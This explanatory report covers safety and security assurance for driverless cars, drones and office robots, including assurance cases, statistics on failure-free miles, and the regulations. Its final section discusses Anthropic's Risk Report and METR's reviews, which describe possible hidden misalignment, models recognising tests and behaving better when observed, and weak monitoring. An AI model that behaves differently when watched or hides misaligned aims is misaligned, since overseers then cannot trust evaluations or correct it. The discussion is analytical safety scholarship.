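Security engineers want to fix a flaw quickly, while safety engineers want to change as little as possible, because test results for the old software may not apply to the new version. Suppose attackers have a 1% chance each day of exploiting a flaw in a driverless fleet's radio software, and retesting the patched version takes three weeks. Waiting for the retest carries a 19% chance of an attack. If the untested patch has a 2% chance of causing equally serious harm, the company should install it first and test it afterwards. Taking the cars off the road for three weeks would avoid both risks but leave passengers without service.

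Good design can make the choice easier. If the radio and braking software run in separate partitions, most of the safety evidence for the brakes remains valid after a change to the radio. Troubitsyna and colleagues report a consensus that current car standards, including ISO 26262, provide no clear method for bringing security risks into a safety assessment. Companies have therefore written their own procedures, which are inconsistent.

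Blocking suspicious commands can let an attacker lock out the owner. Suppose a drone rejects all commands for an hour after receiving five with the wrong code. This prevents anyone from guessing the code, but an attacker can keep the owner locked out by sending five wrong codes every hour. If the code is a long random number, guessing it would take longer than the age of the universe, so the drone can discard wrong codes without locking anyone out.

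A rescuer's commands may also look suspicious even with the right code, for example if they come from a backup station at 3 a.m. and order the drone to do something it has never done before. The drone could accept low-risk commands, such as a request for its position, and require a second code for the rest. But the rescuer would be locked out again if the second code were in an office safe that nobody could open until Monday.

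### Analysing a remote stop command

A remote stop command lets a company halt its driverless cars when it discovers a dangerous fault. Anyone else who can send the command can halt them too. A joint safety and security analysis looks for both accidental and deliberate ways the command could cause harm.

Analysts using System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at MIT, start with unacceptable outcomes and work backwards. For a fleet of 500 cars, these might include hitting somebody, stranding passengers in a dangerous place and blocking an ambulance. The analysts then ask how the stop command could lead to each outcome, for example by arriving when no car needs to stop or by failing to arrive when one does. They look for causes only after identifying these cases.

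| Unsafe event | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole fleet stops without good reason | An operator selects every car instead of one | A thief uses an operator's key | Authenticate commands and stop cars in stages |
| A car with a dangerous fault does not receive the command | It has no mobile signal | Somebody jams the signal | The car can detect serious faults and stop by itself |
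| A car obeys an old command | The network delivers it late | Somebody records a real command and sends it again | Each command expires and works only once |
| A car stops on a railway crossing | The operator's map is out of date | An attacker chooses the moment | The car checks its surroundings before stopping |
| A car moves off while somebody is beneath it | An operator releases the wrong car | Somebody forges a release command | The car stays still until a local check confirms that it is clear |

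Authentication shows that a command came from somebody with a valid key, but that person may be a thief or an operator making a mistake. Stopping cars in stages limits the harm. If the system stops at most ten cars a minute and staff cancel a stolen key after five minutes, the thief can stop only 50 cars instead of 500.

The same limit is dangerous in a real emergency. If the company discovers that the brakes could fail on every car, it needs 50 minutes to stop the fleet. It could let two operators lift the limit together, each with their own key. They should store the keys separately so that an attacker can't get both in one break-in.

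Local checks can catch a bad command from a valid sender. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) describes a simulation in which a nearly stationary car received a false report of another vehicle's speed. The car accelerated and, two seconds later, hit the other vehicle, which was stationary, at 6.6 metres a second. A working distance sensor could have shown the car that the road ahead was blocked. Similarly, a car that receives a stop command should choose a suitable place to stop instead of braking immediately.

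But a car with faulty software might never find a suitable place to stop. Engineers could give it a minute to stop by itself, after which a backup controller would brake. The backup might stop the car somewhere inconvenient or even dangerous, so the time limit should depend on the reason for the command to stop. A minute is reasonable for a broken door sensor but much too long if the car is dragging a pedestrian.

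### One analysis or two

Specialists disagree about whether one team should analyse safety and security together. *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods* (Chockalingam, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues, 2017) identified seven methods that combine the two. Some assess safety and security risks one after the other, while others assess them at the same time.

The main argument for combining safety and security analysis is that it can reveal conflicts while the design is still easy to change. Safety analysts working alone might require the company to be able to stop all 500 cars at once, and security analysts might limit it to stopping ten a minute. Both requirements are sensible, but nobody might notice the conflict until programmers try to implement them. Troubitsyna and colleagues favour a unified approach partly because companies often keep the two teams apart.

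The argument for analysing safety and security separately is that the two analyses need different skills and evidence. *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (2020) argues that safety and security risks are not equivalent, though it acknowledges the temptation to express both as a single number. In the shuttle bus example, 99% of the total risk of one in 9,900 comes from a guess about the attacker, so a company that reported only the total would make its estimate look precise and hide how little it knew.

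*Assuring Safety and Security* (Johnson, 2020) proposes keeping safety and security analyses separate but exchanging results at agreed points. For example, the security team might report that a stolen key could stop every car, and the safety team might reply that more than 50 stopped cars would seriously delay ambulances. The security team could then limit stops to no more than 50 cars. A partial evaluation on case studies found the approach somewhat useful for linking safety and security risks and identifying organisational gaps.

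There is little evidence about which approach finds more hazards. The survey *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) found that the joint methods it reviewed mostly merged existing techniques, and that nobody had applied them in a large case study. It compares what the methods can represent but doesn't measure how many hazards they find. A better comparison would give similar teams the same design with known problems, then record how many each team found and how long it took.

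Merging the analyses also takes more work than adding a few meetings, because specialists have to learn new methods and rewrite existing evidence. A company that already has two competent teams would probably get most of the benefit by requiring both to approve any change to a shared mechanism, such as the remote stop.

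## Making the case that a system is safe enough to run alone

Before a company lets a machine run without a supervisor, someone has to decide that the evidence is good enough. Test reports alone aren't enough, because they don't show which dangers the tests left out. An *assurance case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure in a stated use. It divides one broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly. Engineers usually call it a safety case if it covers only safety.

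### A delivery robot in an office

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at the University of York for building safety arguments. The top claim in SACE is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its working life. This claim rests on two others, that the system is safe in the conditions its designers planned for and that it stays safe if it leaves them.

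One of the guide's examples is a robot that carries small packages around an office, where people load and unload it. Suppose its owner wants to claim that it may work unsupervised on three floors of one building. The table shows part of the case for this claim, with invented evidence.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The owner has described the building in enough detail | A survey of every corridor, including what the walls and doors are made of | A tenant has since put up a glass partition |
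| The owner has identified the dangerous situations | A hazard analysis and six months of supervised runs | Nobody considered a toddler visiting the office |
| Slowing to 0.5 metres a second at blind corners prevents collisions | A calculation of the stopping distance | The floor is wet |
| The robot does slow down at blind corners | 2,000 test runs | The owner has updated the software since the tests |
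| The robot stays safe outside the planned conditions | Tests on other floors and in the dark | The robot does not recognise that it has left its area |
| Outsiders cannot take control of the robot | Attempts by hired experts to break in | A former employee still has a working password |

SACE concentrates on safety, so the last row adds a security claim.

The calculation in the third row might be based on the robot braking at 1 metre per second squared after a delay of 0.3 seconds. It would then need about 28 centimetres to stop from 0.5 metres a second, so it could stop for somebody standing 60 centimetres beyond the corner. If a wet floor cut its braking to a quarter, it would need 65 centimetres and would hit them. The original claim was therefore false on wet floors, even though the arithmetic was correct.

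Engineers call such a doubt a *defeater*. Looking for defeaters often leads to design changes. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a laser sensor may miss a translucent wall, and they propose adding a different type of sensor. SACE also marks where a case needs an extra argument about confidence. For example, a list of hazards should come with reasons to believe it is complete enough.

The method assumes that somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe", and Hawkins and colleagues note that the engineers who judge a car's risk acceptable are often not the people who bear it. The method also covers only the work done before deployment and focuses on one system at a time. A sound case for a single driverless car could therefore miss problems involving many cars, such as the queue for remote assistance that formed in San Francisco.

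### Leaving the planned conditions

SACE calls the planned conditions the operational domain model, a generalisation of the operational design domain used for cars. The safety case must show that the system can detect the boundary of these conditions, has a strategy for limiting risk outside them, and can leave and re-enter them safely.

Systems often cannot measure the boundary directly. In one of the guide's examples, a car may drive itself only up to a certain intensity of rain. It uses the rain sensor that controls its automatic wipers and treats the wipers' fastest setting as the boundary, which is acceptable because the wipers reach that setting before the rain reaches the limit. In another example, a drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 kilometres an hour treats 12 kilometres an hour as its limit, to leave a margin for late or inaccurate readings.

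Recognition also has to be quick. Suppose somebody takes the office robot down to the car park in the lift. If the robot moves at 1.5 metres a second and needs eight seconds to detect that its surroundings don't match its map, it can travel 12 metres among moving cars in that time. But a robot that reacts to the slightest mismatch would switch in and out of autonomous mode all day, so designers may make it stay out of that mode for a minimum time.

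The guide's model has four states, because a system can be inside or outside the planned conditions and can be operating autonomously or not. Two of the 12 possible changes between these states should never happen, and both involve switching on autonomous operation while the system is outside the planned conditions.

How a system should respond outside its operating boundary depends on the machine. A submersible that has sunk too deep can rise again, but a car has no control over extreme weather. Handing control to a person is often too slow. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took about 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over from an automated car. At motorway speed, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time. The office robot can usually stop, but it must not block a fire exit.

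The part of a safety case that deals with outside conditions is weaker than the rest, because engineers can analyse only the conditions they can imagine. Tests can sample some of those conditions, but nobody can say what share of all possible conditions the tests cover.

### What failure-free miles can show

Operating experience can reveal hazards that nobody imagined beforehand. But serious accidents are rare, so it takes a very long time to show that their rate is low enough.

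Suppose accidents happen independently at a constant rate *r* per hour. The chance of having none in *n* hours is

e^(−rn)

The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of *r* that makes this chance 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the bound is

r ≈ 3/n

If the office robot runs for 3,000 hours without hurting anyone, its owner can be 95% confident that it injures people less than once every 1,000 hours. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 hours are too few to show it. The same rule gives the earlier figure of about 300 staged faults needed to show that an attendant catches 99% of them.

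To show that a driverless car has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, testers would have to drive it about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. In a 2016 RAND report, "Driving to Safety", Kalra and Paddock made a similar calculation using the American traffic death rate. They found that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to drive far enough.

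Each fatal crash along the way raises the requirement.

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed to show fewer than one per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 million |
| 1 | 474 million |
| 2 | 630 million |
| 3 | 775 million |

A car also has to be much safer than the target to have a good chance of passing. A car that averages exactly one fatal crash per 100 million miles has a 5% chance of driving 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A car five times safer has only about a 55% chance.

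All this assumes a constant rate, which a software update may change. Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles a week and receives an update every six weeks. Each version then covers 12 million miles, and if it has no fatal crashes, the upper bound on its rate is 25 per 100 million miles. The company can count miles from earlier versions only if it has a good argument that the update did not change the relevant behaviour, which is much harder to show for a retrained neural network than for a new seat heater control.

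### Evidence that supplements mileage

Companies therefore combine mileage with other evidence, and each kind adds an assumption.

| Evidence | What it adds | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Many rare or dangerous situations at little cost | The simulated world resembles the real one where it matters |
| Fault injection | A measured coverage for protective mechanisms | The introduced faults resemble those that will occur |
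| Mathematical proof | Every case within a model | The model fits the machine, and the proved property captures the safety requirement |
| Staged release | Experience in real use while few people are exposed | Early stages resemble later ones, and somebody notices the harm |

In *fault injection*, engineers deliberately introduce faults to see whether the system handles them. This can greatly shorten testing. Suppose the office robot's distance sensor goes blank once every 500 hours, and the robot will hit somebody if it fails to stop. Engineers blank the sensor 3,000 times, and the robot stops every time. By the 3/n rule, the robot fails to stop at most once in 1,000 blank readings, so this fault causes a collision at most once in 500,000 hours. Showing the same thing in ordinary operation would take 1.5 million hours, or about 51 years for ten robots working eight hours every day.

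The result assumes that the sensor goes blank when it fails. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that analysts also look for information that is "incorrect but 'believable'", such as a reading that shows a clear corridor when someone is standing in it. If one sensor failure in 20 is of this kind and the robot fails to detect half of those, it hits somebody once every 20,000 hours, which is 25 times the rate estimated from the tests.

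Simulation has a similar weakness. Engineers can compare it with real runs and correct it, but most of those runs are ordinary, and close agreement in an empty corridor is poor evidence that the simulation is accurate for a crowded one. Connecting the robot's real sensors or computer to the simulation helps, because less of the test is then simulated.

Proofs work best on small trusted parts, such as the monitors and recovery functions that the aviation standard ASTM F3269 requires. Nobody can prove that a neural network will recognise every toddler. Hawkins and colleagues recommend using proofs cautiously and alongside testing.

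In a staged release, the 3/n rule helps set the size of each step. After 3,000 hours without an injury, the upper bound on the injury rate is one per 1,000 hours. A next stage of 300 hours should therefore cause no more than 0.3 injuries on average, while a stage of 30,000 hours could cause 30. According to Paoletto, Waymo also expands in stages, moving from closed-course trials to phased testing on public roads. When it moves to a new city, the earlier miles are weaker evidence of safety because they were driven on different roads.

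Different kinds of evidence can also share a mistake, for example if the simulation, the proof and the stopping-distance calculation all use the braking figure for a dry floor.

### Cases that change during operation

A safety case written before deployment goes out of date when the robot's surroundings change, such as when a tenant moves a wall. In 2015, Denney, Pai and Habli proposed *dynamic safety cases*, which link claims to operating data and alert engineers to revisit a claim when its data change. The office robot's case might assume that the robot makes at most one emergency stop per 100 hours. If the log records four in that time, people may be appearing at corners more often than expected, and the owner can lower the robot's speed while investigating.

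The objection to letting people revise a safety argument is that they can change it to fit a decision they have already made. If there are four stops per 100 hours, a manager may find it easier to raise the limit to five than to slow down deliveries. Nancy Leveson has criticised safety cases in general on similar grounds, arguing that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

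In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case, completed the year before the accident, had missed the dangers that led to the fire. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying, which had turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise.

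The Nimrod's safety case was conventional, so refusing to update a case does not prevent this kind of reasoning. The system may also change, leaving the case out of date. Companies can reduce the risk by deciding in advance which results will trigger a restriction, recording every change to those limits, and requiring approval from someone who does not benefit from continued operation. They can also pay a reviewer to look for defeaters. None of these measures helps much if managers can overrule the reviewer without giving reasons.

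### Rules for cars with no driver

Regulators also have to choose between judging an argument and setting a test. In Europe, a car maker needs official approval for a vehicle type before selling it, while Kröger and Brettin describe the American approach as voluntary self-assessment. EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets the approval rules for fully automated vehicles. As adopted in 2022, it covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, travel between fixed points, or park themselves.

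The manufacturer must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and the authorities examine the manufacturer's safety management and documents and test the vehicle. The regulation suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, but manufacturers may use other measures. Demonstrating that target with driving data alone would take 30 million hours without a death, by the 3/n rule. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles running 12 hours a day would need over four and a half years to do this, so approval has to rest largely on other evidence.

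The EU regulation does not require a remote operator. If the manufacturer's safety concept includes one, the car must show the operator its interior and surroundings. Under German rules, the operator checks and accepts manoeuvres that the car proposes for returning to traffic. Under Swiss rules, only a driver on the spot may move a stopped car that cannot move off by itself. The rules for resuming after a stop remain incomplete, as discussed earlier.

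The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists the new UN Regulation No. 185 as covering cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. Under the usual treaty procedure, a new regulation takes effect six months after the UN notifies member countries, unless too many object, so this one will probably take effect in early 2027.

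The forum also adopted a parallel global technical regulation under a different treaty, whose members include the United States and China. Those countries must write it into their own law before it becomes binding. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the regulation requires virtual, track and road testing, a safety management system, a safety case, and monitoring after deployment.

The UN rules rely on these arguments and reports more than on fixed pass marks. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft rules, notes that they set no single performance threshold. This avoids a narrow test that manufacturers could design their cars to pass, but two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same safety case. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA supports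 the rules but regards them as a beginning and not a "definitive validation of this technology".

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. A company that carries paying passengers also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission. A driverless car must have a communication link to a remote operator, and the company must give police and firefighters a plan for dealing with its cars. Under a state law that took effect in July 2026, police can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Companies must also direct their cars away from an emergency within two minutes of an official message.

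| | EU Regulation 2022/1426 | UN rules of June 2026 | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Approval of each vehicle type | Approval of each type under Regulation No. 185; national law decides under the parallel rules | Separate permits for testing and deployment |
| Main evidence | Documents, audits and tests | Safety case, audits and tests | Company's certifications and testing record |
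| Remote operator | Depends on the manufacturer's safety concept | Depends on the manufacturer's safety concept | Communication link required |
| After approval | Reports from the manufacturer | Monitoring and reports | Reports; the state can restrict or suspend permits |

### What California's freeway restriction changed

A regulator can withdraw part of a permission. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's robotaxis from freeways but still allowed them on city streets. The restriction applies to the company's permits for both deployment and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). In 2023, by contrast, the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits altogether.

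KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the freeway restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems. The company's own pause is broader and covers all five areas where it had offered freeway trips. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists these as the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

Three Waymos entered a closure on Highway 101, with no collision or injury. Crash statistics would have given the department no reason to act, but it acted because the mistake was repeated and could lead to a crash. Serious crashes are too rare to measure quickly, so regulators have to rely on such warnings, although nobody knows exactly how many closed-lane incidents correspond to one death.

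In assurance-case terms, the state has removed freeways from the planned conditions and left the rest of the argument unchanged. That is reasonable if the problem is specific to freeways. But the same cars also meet cones and police officers on city streets, where lower speeds make a mistake less dangerous but not less likely. Evidence that the cars handle closures on those streets would strengthen the case for letting them continue.

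### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act appears to require human oversight that many autonomous systems cannot support. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state.

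The article does not require a person to approve each action. The measures it requires depend on the system's risks, autonomy and context, and the provider may build some of these measures into the system. Suppose an AI system protects an electricity grid by cutting off some districts within a fifth of a second of a fault. Nobody can review that decision in time, but an operator can decide beforehand that the system may never cut off a hospital, watch for unusual behaviour, restore supply afterwards, and switch the system off. If the operator switches it off, a simpler protective device must take over to keep the grid safe.

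This seems the most workable reading, but it is open to challenge. Setting limits and reviewing results may not count as effective oversight if one wrong action can cause a blackout before the operator responds. The provider would then need strong evidence that the automatic limits work. Regulators and courts have not yet settled how much automation Article 14 allows.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses, including parts of critical infrastructure, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, it moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

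Article 14 does not apply directly to driverless cars or aircraft, because the Act leaves them to their own safety laws. Lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they update those laws. Whether Article 14 covers an AI agent depends on the agent's use. It probably covers an agent that screens job applicants, but usually not one that orders spare parts.

### METR's review of Anthropic's case

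AI developers have begun to write something like assurance cases for their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from less pervasive kinds.

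The report also names possible defeaters. The models may be more capable than they appear, or they may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and behave better during them. The second problem has no close equivalent for the delivery robot, which drives the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. The report includes a review by Claude, but that is a weak check on whether Claude can be trusted.

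METR, the evaluation group that also investigated OpenAI's incident, published a more independent check in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They placed less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

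The argument that a model is safe because it isn't capable of causing a catastrophe can be sound, but it gives little assurance about stronger models. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is capable enough, a 10% chance that such a model would try, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail. The overall risk is 0.05%. If the next model has a 50% chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 2.5%, which is 50 times higher. These numbers are invented, and nobody can yet measure the real ones well.

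Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR used wider access to examine another danger, that AI might speed up AI research faster than people can manage. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

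METR had better access, but outside readers still saw less of the evidence than it did. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Readers therefore cannot fully check how the evidence supports METR's conclusion.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control and companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. Anthropic's numbered claims are a step towards that precision, but phrases such as "somewhat unlikely" leave room for disagreement about what evidence would prove the claims wrong. An office manager can test the claim about the robot's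 braking by wetting the floor, but specialists have not agreed on a comparable test for hidden misalignment.
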